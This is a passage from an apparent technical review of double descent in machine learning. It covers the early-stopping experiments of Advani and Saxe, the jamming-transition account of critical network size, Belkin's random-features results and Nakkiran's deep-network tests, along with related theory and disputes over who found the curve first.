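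Their inputs also vary equally in every direction. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, dropped this assumption and solved a linear model in which the student learns quickly along one group of input directions and slowly along another. The teacher's signal stands out from the noise in the student's weights only for a limited period of training, before overfitting hides it again.

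### Networks with a random first layer

Advani and Saxe tested these ideas on nonlinear networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), hidden units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The teacher network had 15 inputs and 30 hidden ReLUs, and noise in its output gave an SNR of 1. The student networks had one hidden layer and learned from 300 samples. Advani and Saxe averaged the results over 50 random seeds.

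The first group of student networks were random-features models, so the linear theory should apply to them as long as the eigenvalues of the hidden layer behave similarly. Advani and Saxe checked this in networks with 100 inputs and 1,000 samples. With 500 hidden units, a gap separated the eigenvalues from zero. With 1,000 the gap was gone, and with 2,000 half of the eigenvalues were zero and a gap separated them from the rest. The small eigenvalues approximately followed the Marchenko-Pastur distribution, but a separate cluster of 100 larger ones, as many as there were inputs, did not.

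Overtraining was worst near 300 hidden units, the same as the number of training samples, as the linear theory implies. At this noise level, if training stopped when each student's test error was lowest, test error kept falling with size, and the best student was the largest, with 16,326 hidden units. If training continued for a very long time, the best student had only about 60 hidden units. Test error fell again beyond the peak at 300, but it stayed above the error of that smaller student.

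Advani and Saxe could only simulate this case, because the hidden units are nonlinear. In *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, Bodin and Macris (2021) calculated the whole course of training for large random-features models that learn a noisy linear rule. Near p = n, the test error first reaches a minimum, and the peak develops afterwards. In one of their examples, stopping at a time t between 1 and 10 gave a lower test error than training until t = 10¹⁰, when the peak was fully visible.

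### Networks with both layers trained

Advani and Saxe trained both layers in a second group of student networks, so a student with H hidden units had 16H parameters, and the number of parameters equalled the number of training samples at about 19 hidden units. The peak in overtraining moved to about this size, which is good evidence that the number of trained parameters, not the number of hidden units, determines its position. Students of about this size were also the smallest to reach zero training error after long training.

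Very large students again did best with early stopping. One with 34,430 hidden units (about 550,000 parameters) performed well after training on 300 samples. Without early stopping, the lowest test error came from a student with about 5 hidden units.

These networks departed from the linear theory in one respect. At p = n, the test error of the students with a random first layer kept growing for as long as training continued, while with both layers trained it seemed to level off, though at a much higher value than at other sizes.

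Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, gave an approximate theory for training both layers, in which the number of samples grows with the width of the network. The network first learns which features of the input matter, and its training and test errors fall together. The test error then hardly changes for a long time. Overfitting only begins after a time proportional to the number of hidden units, so it starts later in wider networks. The network then fits the noise and gradually loses the features it had learned. As in the linear model, the initial weights have to be small, because the early bias toward simple solutions disappears if the network starts out complex.

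### Handwritten digits

Advani and Saxe repeated both experiments on real data, using 1,024 images of handwritten 7s and 9s from the MNIST collection. Each image had 784 pixels, the target was +1 for one digit and −1 for the other, and the networks again minimised the squared error. The largest networks had the lowest test error, even late in training, and overtraining was worst at intermediate sizes.

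The evidence for a peak at p = n is weaker here than in the simulations. Training stopped after 5,000 epochs for lack of computing power, whereas the other experiments ran for 75,000 to 150,000, and the theory predicts that a short run flattens the peak. The largest network had 1,740 hidden units. With a random first layer, that is only 1.7 times the number of samples, so the experiment can show little of how the error falls beyond the peak. With both layers trained, each hidden unit adds 785 parameters, so p passes n between one and two hidden units and there are hardly any smaller networks for comparison. The experiment shows that large networks need not overfit on real images, but it cannot locate the peak precisely.

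### A bound that falls as the network grows

Standard learning theory did not explain these results. One of its tools, Rademacher complexity, measures how well, on average, a class of networks can fit random labels of +1 and −1. If it is low, the test error cannot be much higher than the training error. But a network with a random first layer and more than n hidden units can fit any labels, so the measure gives no useful bound on its test error. Rademacher complexity also increases with network size, whereas overtraining decreases as networks grow beyond the peak.

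Like Bartlett in 1998, Advani and Saxe turned to the size of the weights. They calculated how large the output weights can become if gradient descent starts from zero. Frozen directions contribute nothing, and along every other direction the eigenvalue limits how far the weight can grow. The resulting bound on the complexity is roughly proportional to

√(min(n, H)/n) / λ_min

where H is the number of hidden units and λ_min the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the hidden layer. Once H exceeds n, the square root stays at 1 while λ_min increases, so the bound falls as the network grows. It reproduces the shape of the curves in the simulations, though not the actual errors.

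### Three sources of error

The journal version divides the test error of a fully trained network with a random first layer into three parts:

- **Approximation error** is what would remain if the output weights were the best possible ones for that network. It is large when the network is too small for the task.
- **Null-space error** comes from the directions in which the hidden layer has no data, so that the network cannot learn there. It is zero until the number of hidden units exceeds the number of samples.
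- **Overfitting error** comes from having a finite training set. It depends on the small eigenvalues of the hidden layer and peaks where the number of parameters equals the number of samples.

Advani and Saxe measured the three parts with a noiseless teacher that had 20 hidden units, using 50 samples and 500 trials. The test error still peaked near 50 hidden units. The students could not reproduce the teacher exactly, and the part they missed acted as noise, as it does when a linear model has to fit a curved relationship. To check this, Advani and Saxe replaced that part of the targets with random noise of the same variance, and the test error was nearly the same.

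As a network grows, its approximation error falls, which lowers this effective noise until the network has more parameters than samples. The noise then levels off, and further improvement comes from the widening eigengap.

Large initial weights increase only the null-space error. In the experiments with 50 samples, large initial weights made a network with 200 hidden units much worse but had little effect on one with 10.

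### When a large network loses to a small one

Real noise in the targets adds to the approximation error of every network, and increasing the network's size can't remove it. After full training on 50 samples with clean targets, the network with 200 hidden units performed better than the one with 10 because its approximation error was much lower. With noisy targets, the smaller network performed better, because the larger network's advantage in approximation error mattered less and its overfitting error was larger.

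For 50 samples, the formulas for Gaussian inputs in the previous section show that fitted noise adds about 0.26σ² to the test error of a model with 10 parameters and 0.34σ² to that of a model with 200. The difference of 0.08σ² is negligible when σ² is small, but a large enough σ² makes it outweigh what the larger model gains by expressing the rule better.

In a linear model, the test error from fitting noise would shrink towards zero as p increased further. In a ReLU network with a fixed number of inputs, this error levels off because new random hidden units increasingly resemble the existing ones, so enlarging the network does not eliminate it.

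Advani and Saxe confirmed the effect of noise with the 300-sample task and a random first layer, at two very different noise levels:

| SNR | Best size after full training | Effect of early stopping on the largest networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Small | Test error remains poor |
| 10 | The largest, 16,326 hidden units | Almost none |

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0.01, the targets are almost pure noise. Every network with more than 300 hidden units could memorise them, but none predicted new targets well. At an SNR of 10, networks of the same sizes came close to the lowest possible test error without early stopping. Test error followed a double descent curve in both cases, with a peak near 300 hidden units whose height was roughly proportional to the noise variance. The largest networks had the lowest test error only at the higher SNR. Later theorems give more general conditions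 under which the largest model has the lowest test error.

These results also show why a network's ability to memorise random labels is a poor guide to how it will do on real ones. In the linear theory, noisier targets take only slightly longer to memorise, because the time grows with the logarithm of the noise. How well the network then predicts depends on whether the data contained a rule strong enough to learn.

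Advani and Saxe concluded that with many parameters and little noise, a larger network does not have higher test error as long as its initial weights are small. They believed that successful deep networks usually work under those first two conditions, but they tested only networks with a single hidden layer and left open whether the result holds for deeper ones.

More recent experiments suggest that depth can make early stopping unnecessary even with a lot of noise. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,600 correctly labelled photographs and 1,400 photographs of cars with random labels. The networks had about 1, 10 or 100 times as many parameters as samples. Small networks and those with fixed features overtrained as they memorised the cars. But larger and deeper convolutional networks,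 the standard type for images, had their lowest test error on cats and dogs after they had memorised every car.

It isn't known how these networks do this, but Boncoraglio and Zdeborová proved that it is possible in a simpler model, a kernel method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Part of this measure is linear and learns the rule, while the rest lets the model memorise random labels. Let b be the strength of the memorising part divided by that of the linear part. Once the model fits every label exactly, its response along a direction with eigenvalue λ is proportional to λ/(λ + b), the formula for ridge regression with a penalty of b. The memorising part fits the random labels, and the rest of the model behaves as if it had been regularised.

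Early stopping helps in this model only if b is below a threshold that depends on the share of random labels and not on the number of samples. With 20% random labels, the threshold is about 1.45. A model with b at the threshold, trained until it fits every label, has a lower test error than a model with any other kernel of this family, stopped at any time.

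## Where the peak sits as networks grow, 2018 onwards

Test error peaks where a network can only just fit its training data, so the peak's position depends on how many parameters the network needs to fit n samples. A linear model needs n. Advani and Saxe found that networks with one trained hidden layer and a squared error need about the same number. In 2018, a group of physicists based mainly in Lausanne and Paris began measuring this number in deeper networks that sort inputs into two classes. The critical size, p*, is the smallest number of parameters with which training fits every sample.

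### Unsatisfied samples and touching particles

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, compared fitting data to packing soft particles into a box. The particles repel one another only if they overlap, so a loose collection has zero energy. As the density rises, overlaps become unavoidable and the collection turns into a rigid solid, a change physicists call jamming.

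The comparison needs a training error with a similar cutoff, which the quadratic hinge loss provides. Each target y is +1 or −1, and the network's output f(x) has to be on the correct side of zero by a margin m. A sample adds

½ × max(0, m − y f(x))²

to the total. If the output clears the margin, the sample adds nothing, just as two particles that don't touch add no energy. If the output falls short, the sample is unsatisfied, even if the sign is correct.

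| Soft particles | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Positions of the particles | Parameters |
| A pair of particles | A training sample |
| Overlap of the pair | Shortfall from the margin |
| Energy | Training error |
| Density | Samples per parameter, n/p |

The comparison also gives an upper limit on p*. Suppose that training gets stuck at a very small training error, with u samples unsatisfied. Two conditions then apply:

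- Each unsatisfied sample almost meets its margin, which gives one equation in the p parameters. In general, these equations have a common solution only if u is at most p.
- No small change in the parameters lowers the training error any further. The unsatisfied samples make the error curve upwards in at most u directions. The curvature of the network's own output makes it curve downwards in a fraction c of all p directions. Training is stuck only if the upward curvature outweighs the downward curvature everywhere, so u must be at least cp.

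Since u can't exceed n, training can get stuck only if p is at most n/c. Geiger and colleagues measured c as about 0.43 for networks with smooth tanh units, so p* is below about 2.3n. For ReLU networks c is 1/2, but the kinks in the network's output can also hold the parameters in place, which raises the limit on p* to 4n. The argument assumes that c stays well above zero in large networks, which Geiger and colleagues observed but did not prove.

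For spheres c is 1, because moving a sphere sideways always takes it further from its neighbour. Spheres therefore jam when the number of contacts equals the number of coordinates. An ellipse can rotate into its neighbour, so c is smaller and ellipses jam with fewer contacts. Deep networks resemble ellipses by this measure, so there is no reason to expect their threshold to be exactly one sample per parameter.

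### Measured critical sizes

Geiger and colleagues first used random inputs with random labels, which contain no rule to learn. They started with a network wide enough to fit everything and made it narrower, at constant depth, until training failed. With long training, the number of parameters at which this happened, p*, was proportional to the number of samples, n. In ReLU networks with about 8,000 parameters, training satisfied every sample when n/p was below 2.8. Above 2.9, the number of unsatisfied samples jumped to about 0.75 per parameter. Therefore p* was about 0.35n, and 8,000 parameters were enough to fit roughly 23,000 random labels. Networks with two, three and five hidden layers gave the same result.

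With real labels, the task was to tell odd from even handwritten digits, after reducing each image to the ten numbers that capture most of its variation. Here p* was much smaller than for the same number of random labels, and it grew more slowly than n. Geiger and colleagues could not rule out that it eventually stops growing.

The choice of loss function made little difference. Networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, began to classify every training sample correctly at a similar size to those trained with the hinge loss. The transition was less sharp with cross-entropy because that loss, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))), is never exactly zero, so the weights keep growing slowly for as long as training continues. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the test error was 3.72% with cross-entropy and between 3.61% and 3.82% in three runs with the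 hinge loss.

The training algorithm and batch size shifted p* slightly. Training time mattered more, because after a short run on a large data set, some errors remained whatever the size of the network.

### Test error at the critical size

In *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) connected p* with test error by training networks with five hidden layers on three subsets of the digits. For each subset, test error fell, rose to a sharp peak and then fell slowly as the networks grew. The peaks occurred at different network sizes, but they lined up when the researchers divided each size by the p* for its subset. Dividing by n would not have aligned them as well, because p* is not proportional to n for these data. They conclude that p* differs from n, although some earlier studies had assumed the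 two were equal.

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, attribute the peak to very large outputs. A network whose number of parameters p is just above the critical size p* can fit the data only with margins that are tiny compared with its typical output. To reach the required margin, training has to multiply all the outputs by a large factor. If the achievable margin grows in proportion to p − p*, the outputs are proportional to 1/(p − p*), so a network 1% above the critical size has outputs ten times as large as one 10% above it. Geiger and colleagues argue that these large outputs make the boundary between the classes unstable, which raises the test error.

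Their measurements fit this power law, although they adjusted p* to get the straightest line. The assumption about margins is known to be true only for the perceptron, a network without hidden units. The outputs also take time to grow, so they stay finite in any real training run.

### Why test error falls again

Beyond the critical size, every network fits the training data. Geiger and colleagues explain the further improvement by the randomness of the initial weights. Two networks of the same size, trained on the same samples from different initial weights, give different outputs for new inputs. This is a kind of variance, but over initial weights instead of training sets. Their argument has three steps:

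1. The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. It is a sum over all parameters, which in a wide network works like an average over the hidden units. With H units per layer, its random part shrinks as 1/√H. Since p grows as H² at constant depth, the outputs fluctuate by an amount proportional to p^(−1/4).
2. These fluctuations move the boundary between the classes. Movements in opposite directions largely cancel in their effect on the average test error, and what remains is proportional to the square of the movement.
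3. The test error therefore exceeds that of an infinitely wide network by an amount roughly proportional to p^(−1/2).

With sixteen times as many parameters, the fluctuation halves and the excess test error drops to a quarter.

Geiger and colleagues tested this on 10,000 digits, with 20 sets of initial weights for each network size. Adding a correction for smaller networks, they fitted the test error with

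0.054 + 6.4 p^(−1/2) − 49 p^(−3/4)

This gives 6.6% at 100,000 parameters and 5.9% at a million. The agreement with theory is good but not exact. When the exponent is fitted to the data, the part of the error due to fluctuations falls as p^(−0.42).

If chance differences between networks cause the excess error, averaging the outputs of many networks should remove it at any size. In this more direct test, the averaged output of 20 networks had a nearly constant test error beyond p*. On this task, then, larger networks learn much the same rule on average as smaller ones, but more consistently.

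On CIFAR-10, Geiger and colleagues used convolutional networks, whose critical size was 24 to 28 filters per layer. Single networks with 40 to 64 filters classified between 67% and 72% of new images correctly, and the best single networks, with 1,280 filters, about 77.5%. But averaging 20 networks with 64 filters gave 80.7%, the best result at any size. Random variation between networks can't fully explain these results, because the averages were also worse for very wide networks. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the cause is that the kernel changes more during training in narrower networks. They recommend averaging networks a few times larger than p*, since outputs vary too much at p* itself.

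The kernel argument applies best to lazy training, in which a network's weights barely change. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020), in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, therefore varied the scale of the initial outputs. A large scale makes training lazy, while a small one lets the hidden units learn features of the data. In both cases they found the peak, and averaging 20 networks removed it. The critical size also changed with the scale, and was smaller where the averaged networks had lower test error. They suggest that an easier rule takes fewer parameters to fit.

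### How much a network can fit in theory

These experiments measured what training achieved, whereas theorems on fitting capacity usually concern what a network could fit with the best possible parameters. Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, trace these theorems back to Thomas Cover, who proved in 1965 that a single unit with d weights can almost certainly fit random labels on slightly fewer than 2d samples, and almost certainly cannot fit them on slightly more. In 1988 Eric Baum proved that a network with H hidden units and d inputs can fit at least Hd labels, and others later proved upper limits of the same order. Capacity is therefore roughly proportional to the number of parameters, but gradient descent may never find the parameters that achieve it.

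Montanari and Zhong studied regression, where the network has to output exact values, not just the correct sign. They considered lazy two-layer networks in which only the first layer learns, so p = Hd. The output of such a network is a linear function of the changes in its weights, so an exact fit for arbitrary targets requires at least n parameters, as in linear regression. Montanari and Zhong proved that this is almost enough for random inputs on a sphere, where an exact fit exists with high probability once p exceeds n times a power of log p.

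Their simulations with 20 inputs suggest that the extra logarithmic factor comes from the proof. The training error dropped sharply to zero at p = n. The test error was high along the line p = n and fell quickly when either number increased.

Gradient descent can find these fits too, if the network's outputs are scaled up enough at the start. With the standard scale, the proof requires p to be far larger than n². Montanari and Zhong think this requirement is probably also a weakness of the proof.

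An upper limit on capacity requires some restriction on the network. With a saw-shaped activation function, a few hidden units can fit any number of points to any chosen accuracy, because the function can oscillate fast enough to pass near all of them. To exclude such fits, Montanari and Zhong limited the size of the weights to L and required a margin of at least δ. The number of random labels that a network can fit is then at most proportional to

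p × log(Ld/δ)

This limit disappears if the margin may be arbitrarily small, so a capacity stated in samples depends on how precisely the network must fit them. Later studies of language models measure capacity in bits.

### Several outputs, and why the count can be wrong

A network with K outputs has K targets to fit per sample, which is why Belkin and colleagues observed the threshold near p = nK. The ten-class hinge loss that Geiger and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 likewise has one term for every sample and class, or 500,000 terms for 50,000 images.

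However, nK counts equations, and a classifier only has to satisfy inequalities. The results for a single output show how much difference this makes:

| Task | Condition on each sample | Samples per parameter at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Exact value | 1 |
| Lazy two-layer network, squared error | Exact value | About 1 |
| Single unit, random labels | Correct sign | 2 |
| Deep ReLU network, random labels | Correct sign, with a margin | 2.8 to 2.9 |
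| Deep ReLU network, odd and even digits | Correct sign, with a margin | More than for random labels, and rising with n |

Some parameters may also be redundant. In a ReLU network, doubling a hidden unit's offset and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, so there is one fewer effective parameter per hidden unit. In one of the digit networks, with five layers of 30 units and about 3,900 parameters, this lowers the count by only about 4%. But the output of a network with purely linear units is always a weighted sum of its d inputs plus a constant, so it has at most d + 1 effective parameters. ReLU units that never activate on the training data add no effective parameters. Spigler and colleagues found that, in well-initialised networks of constant width, the effective number of parameters was close to the full count.

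The number of parameters predicts the threshold well for squared error, and to within a constant factor for random labels. For real labels it gives at best an upper estimate, and only if training lasts long enough. Because the threshold also depends on the training procedure, Nakkiran and colleagues define it using effective model complexity, the largest number of samples the procedure can fit.

### Phase transitions and memory in 2026

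In a phase transition, such as freezing, a small change in one quantity abruptly changes how a large system behaves. The jump in the number of unsatisfied samples is good evidence that something similar happens in deep networks. The dependence of p* on the training method is consistent with this, since the density at which particles jam also depends on how they are packed.

In *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, Li and Goldenfeld (2026) argue that earlier theories based on jamming or the eigenvalues of random matrices don't fully explain the mechanism of the transition, the behaviour close to the threshold, or what happens beyond it, where the training error is zero and the test error still falls. To address this, they solved linear regression trained by stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each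 step.

They calculated what happens if something disturbs the weights during training. When p is below n, further training erases the disturbance. When p is above n, a fraction (p − n)/p of it remains forever, in the directions that Advani and Saxe called frozen. Physicists call a system ergodic if its long-run behavior doesn't depend on its starting point, so ergodicity breaks down at p = n. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which predicts a system's response to a disturbance from its spontaneous fluctuations, also breaks down there.

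Below the threshold, the test error after full training follows the same formula as in Advani and Saxe's work. Above it, with r for the strength of the rule and v for the variance of the initial weights, the error is

(1 − n/p)(r + v) + σ²p/(p − n)

Li and Goldenfeld also showed that the error curves near the threshold all have the same shape. The curves for different values of p/n coincide once time is divided by a factor proportional to 1/(1 − p/n)² and error by one proportional to 1/|1 − p/n|. The resulting curve describes both sides of the threshold, and simulations with 10,000 samples closely matched it.

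Parts of this account are older than the paper suggests. Krogh and Hertz had found in 1990 that training slows in the same way near p = n, and Advani and Saxe had included arbitrary initial weights. Geiger and colleagues had offered a reason for the second descent, though in a different kind of network. The new contributions are the common curve and the description in terms of memory.

Li and Goldenfeld also attribute the good performance of large models to this memory, because it limits how much noise they can fit. Their formula only partly supports this. The first term is the error from what the model can't learn or forget, and it grows with p, while the second term, from noise, falls. In one of their main simulations, the rule and the noise are equally strong, with r = σ² = 1. By the formula, the test error beyond the threshold then never drops below 2, which is the error of a model that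 always outputs zero, so the second descent is useful only if the rule is stronger.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond linear regression. Li and Goldenfeld think similar transitions probably occur in many kinds of network, but they know of no demonstration that behaviour near the threshold is universal. In their review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) explain that no exact fit exists below the threshold, while above it the exact fits usually form a large connected region. Rigorous theories of the peak exist for linear, random-features and kernel models, but they write that a complete one for nonlinear deep networks "remains elusive".

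Near the threshold, the mean squared output grows as 1/|p − n| in linear regression with noisy targets, but approximately as 1/(p − p*)² in deep networks with the hinge loss. Physicists classify transitions by such exponents, so the linear theory probably needs changes to describe the peak in deep classifiers.

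## Double descent named and tested in deep networks, 2018 to 2019

In December 2018, Belkin and colleagues gave the name "double descent" to the curve that test error follows as a model grows. Physicists had already found the peak in deep networks that year, but Belkin and colleagues claimed more broadly that the curve appears in many kinds of model, and that the error beyond the peak typically falls below the lowest point of the U that precedes it. A year later, Nakkiran and colleagues, at Harvard and OpenAI, tested the idea on the deep networks that practitioners use.

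### Random Fourier features

The clearest evidence in the 2018 paper comes from random Fourier features, a random-features model whose hidden units are waves. With H features, the output is

f(x) = a₁e^(i v₁·x) + … + a_H e^(i v_H·x)

Each vector v is random and fixed, and it sets the direction and frequency of one wave across the input space. Training sets only the coefficients a, by least squares. When many choices of a fit the training data exactly, training selects the one with the smallest norm.

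Belkin and colleagues fitted this model to 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. As they added features, the test error fell, rose to a peak at 10,000 features and then fell again. At the peak, the model fitted every training image but could not classify new ones. With many more features, the test error dropped below its first minimum. It was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features, where the model becomes a kernel method.

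The model has ten outputs, one per digit, so a threshold at nK parameters would mean 100,000. The result agrees with that count too. The outputs share the features, but each has its own coefficients, so each output is a separate linear regression with n equations and H unknowns. At the peak, the model has 10,000 features and 100,000 coefficients. (The coefficients are complex numbers, but so are the outputs, which leaves the balance of equations and unknowns unchanged.)

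The threshold was again at 10,000 features for small photographs, house numbers, speech and newsgroup posts, with 10,000 samples of each. Random ReLU units gave curves very similar to those from random waves. For the house numbers, the ReLU version needed a tiny ridge penalty to keep the calculation stable near the threshold, presumably because the singular values there are so close to zero.

### Why more features can give a smoother fit

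Every model beyond the threshold fits the training data exactly, so training error can't explain why some of them predict better than others. Belkin and colleagues looked at the norm of the coefficients, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The norm was largest at 10,000 features and fell steadily as they added more.

As the number of features H approaches the number of training samples n, the coefficients grow because fitting them involves dividing by small singular values, as in linear regression. Beyond n, adding features cannot increase the smallest coefficient norm that fits the training data exactly, because the larger model can reproduce any exact fit of the smaller one by setting the new coefficients to zero.

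For these models, a smaller norm generally means a smoother function. In a one-dimensional example, Belkin's group used random ReLU units to fit ten points. A model with 40 units and one with 4,000 both fit all ten points, but the scaled norm was about 695 for the smaller model and about 159 for the larger one, whose curve was visibly smoother.

Bartlett's theorem of 1998 had already linked small weights to low test error. The 2018 paper adds that a larger model can have smaller weights. It describes the preference for the smoothest exact fit as a form of Occam's razor. This preference helps only if the true rule is fairly smooth, which the authors believe is the case for the data sets they used.

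They also proved a theorem for targets without noise. If f* is the rule and f is any exact fit, both from the kernel method's class of functions, then with high probability the largest error anywhere is below

A e^(−B(n/log n)^(1/d)) × (‖f*‖ + ‖f‖)

where A and B are constants and ‖·‖ is the norm. The minimum-norm fit has the lowest bound, which supports choosing it. But the theorem is of little use for images. With d = 784, increasing n from 10,000 to a million raises (n/log n)^(1/d) only from 1.009 to 1.014, so the bound hardly shrinks with a hundred times as much data. It also does not cover noisy targets, which is where the peak is highest.

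### The two-layer network and its starting weights

In the experiment with 4,000 digits, both layers of the network learned, and the test error again peaked at the threshold of 40,000 parameters. However, Belkin and colleagues trained the networks on the two sides of the threshold differently:

| | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Trained weights of a smaller network, with random weights for the added units | All random |
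| Step size | Cut by 10% every 500 epochs | Constant |
| End of training | At zero classification errors, or after 6,000 epochs | After 6,000 epochs |

They reused weights because small networks are sensitive to their starting weights. With random starting weights, a slightly larger network may get stuck at a higher training error than a smaller one, and this variation can hide the shape of the test error curve. But reuse means that a network just below the threshold starts with weights trained through a series of smaller networks, while one just above it starts with random weights. If the accumulated training raises the test error, some of the drop beyond the threshold comes from the switch to random weights rather than from the larger size.

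Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, repeated the experiment and found that the second descent on MNIST begins exactly at the switch. They conclude that the descent "may well be an artifact." When they trained networks on CIFAR photographs with the same random initialisation at every size, the test error still showed double descent as they added hidden units. However, they dispute that the number of units is the right measure of complexity.

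Belkin's group had run their own control on MNIST, reported in an appendix, in which every network started from random weights. The results varied much more and the training error no longer fell steadily, but the group described the double descent as "still clearly discernible." Reusing weights therefore can't be the whole explanation, even on MNIST. The appendix doesn't mention any change to the step size or the stopping rule, so those differences may have remained.

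A more recent experiment suggests that the peak on MNIST is real but small. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks on 4,000 digits, using independent random starting weights and the same schedule for all sizes. The peak was very small with the original labels and grew as they added label noise. They attribute the small peak to the few digits mislabeled in MNIST. They used cross-entropy where the original experiment used squared error, so the comparison does not show how much of the original peak came from reusing weights. Still, their result makes the height of the original peak a poor guide to what happens with clean labels.

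### Who found it first

Belkin and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting reasons for the curve's "historical absence" from the literature. Classical statistics usually works with a small, fixed set of features, so the model never grows. Statisticians who use more flexible models nearly always regularise them. Random Fourier features were introduced to approximate kernel methods with less computation, which they do only when H is far below n, so few people had a reason to raise H to n. In neural networks, the peak is narrow enough to miss when testing only a few sizes, and early stopping flattens it.

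In a 2020 letter to the same journal, *PNAS*, Loog and colleagues objected that researchers had not overlooked the curve, and pointed to work on linear classifiers from 1989 onwards. Most of those studies varied the number of samples rather than the size of the model, but they argued that the ratio of the two is what matters.

The letter also acknowledges that the 2018 findings go significantly beyond the linear case, because they include two-layer networks and random forests. It adds that some methods may have no peak, such as the linear support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin. But Viering and Loog noted a year later that Spigler's group had found a peak in deep networks trained with the squared hinge loss, which also uses margins.

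Belkin and his co-authors answered in the same issue with a one-page *Reply to Loog et al* (2020). Its subtitle, "Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon", suggests that they considered the peak only part of their finding.

Later authors divide the credit similarly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls double descent "hardly a modern deep learning phenomenon" and traces it to Opper's work three decades earlier. *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* also credits physicists with observing it first, but says its significance for modern machine learning became clear only later. The 2018 paper cites four earlier reports of a similar transition in neural networks, including those by Advani and Saxe and by Spigler's group. It added a common description of very different models, a name, and evidence that the second descent often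 leads to a better model than the first.

### Deep networks of varying width

Nakkiran and colleagues trained three families of network, and within each family they varied only the width:

- **ResNet18**, a standard image network with 18 layers. Its four groups of layers have k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters, and k = 64 gives the usual version.
- **A plain convolutional network (CNN)** with five layers, whose first four also have k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters.
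- **The Transformer**, a network for text, which they used for translation. They varied the number of values that represent each token, a word or piece of a word.

They trained for a long time and generally used no weight decay, so that every network would fit its training data as closely as it could. The ResNet18s trained for 4,000 epochs with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. The CNNs mostly used ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for 500,000 steps, about 1,280 passes through the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10.

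| Data | Network and optimiser | Added label noise | Model-wise double descent | Epoch-wise double descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | 10% or 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, SGD | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, Adam | None | Yes | Not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, SGD | 10% or 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, Adam | None | Yes | No |
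| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, Adam | 10% or 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | CNN, SGD | None | Yes | No |
| Translation | Transformer, Adam | None | Yes | No |

Without added label noise, the test error of ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 only plateaued near the threshold. Replacing some training labels with wrong ones turned the plateau into a peak. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the work that without added label noise the peak is "smaller and easy to miss."

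CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, produced a peak with its original labels, possibly because these labels are less reliable. According to Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, CIFAR-100 contains much more label noise and ambiguity than CIFAR-10. The translation data, which include 160,000 sentences from German versions of TED talks, may be similarly ambiguous. A sentence usually has several good translations but the data contain only one, so part of the target is unpredictable even without mistakes.

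Nakkiran and colleagues regard label noise as a convenient way to make a task harder for the network, not as the essential cause of the peak. In their thought experiment, a fixed but very complicated formula determines which labels to change. These labels contain no true randomness, since a perfect classifier could learn the formula. But a network that cannot express the formula would respond to them exactly as it does to noise, and its test error would have the same peak. Linear models support this view, because the part of the rule that a linear model can't express also acts as noise. *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2023) also reports double descent on clean data sets, contrary to a suggestion that label noise causes it.

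### What moves the peak

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the explanation by making training sets harder to fit. They increased the label noise, used more samples, or applied data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each image, so it has to fit many versions of the same picture. Each change raised the size at which networks first fitted the data, and the peak in test error moved to larger networks along with it. This is stronger evidence than a single curve, in which a peak near that size could be a coincidence.

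These shifts also show that some older complexity measures cannot locate the peak. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not depend on the actual labels, so they stay the same when a researcher corrupts 20% of the labels, even though the peak moves.

The optimiser affects the threshold as well. On CIFAR-10 without noise or augmentation, test error peaked for CNNs trained with Adam but not for those trained with SGD. *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* examines the learning rate, batch size and other settings. It relates the height of the peak to the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. In linear regression, this ratio is highest at p = n.

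Near the threshold, deep networks are also very sensitive to which training labels are wrong. Nakkiran's group trained sets of five ResNet18s, giving each network a different random 15% of wrong labels, and combined the five predictions for each test image by vote. Voting reduced the error most around the threshold. This is consistent with their view that a network at the threshold can fit the training data in essentially only one way.

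### Parameter counts near the peak

The charts in Nakkiran and colleagues' paper show test error against width and not against the number of parameters, but the counts follow from the architecture. The five-layer CNN for CIFAR-10 has

p = 378k² + 152k + 10

which gives 1,558,026 parameters at k = 64. A ResNet18 has about 2,700k² parameters, or 11 million at its standard width. With n = 50,000 and K = 10, the two simple rules for the threshold give these widths:

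| Network | Width k at which p = n (50,000) | Width k at which p = nK (500,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Five-layer CNN | 11 | 36 |
| ResNet18 | 4 | 13 or 14 |

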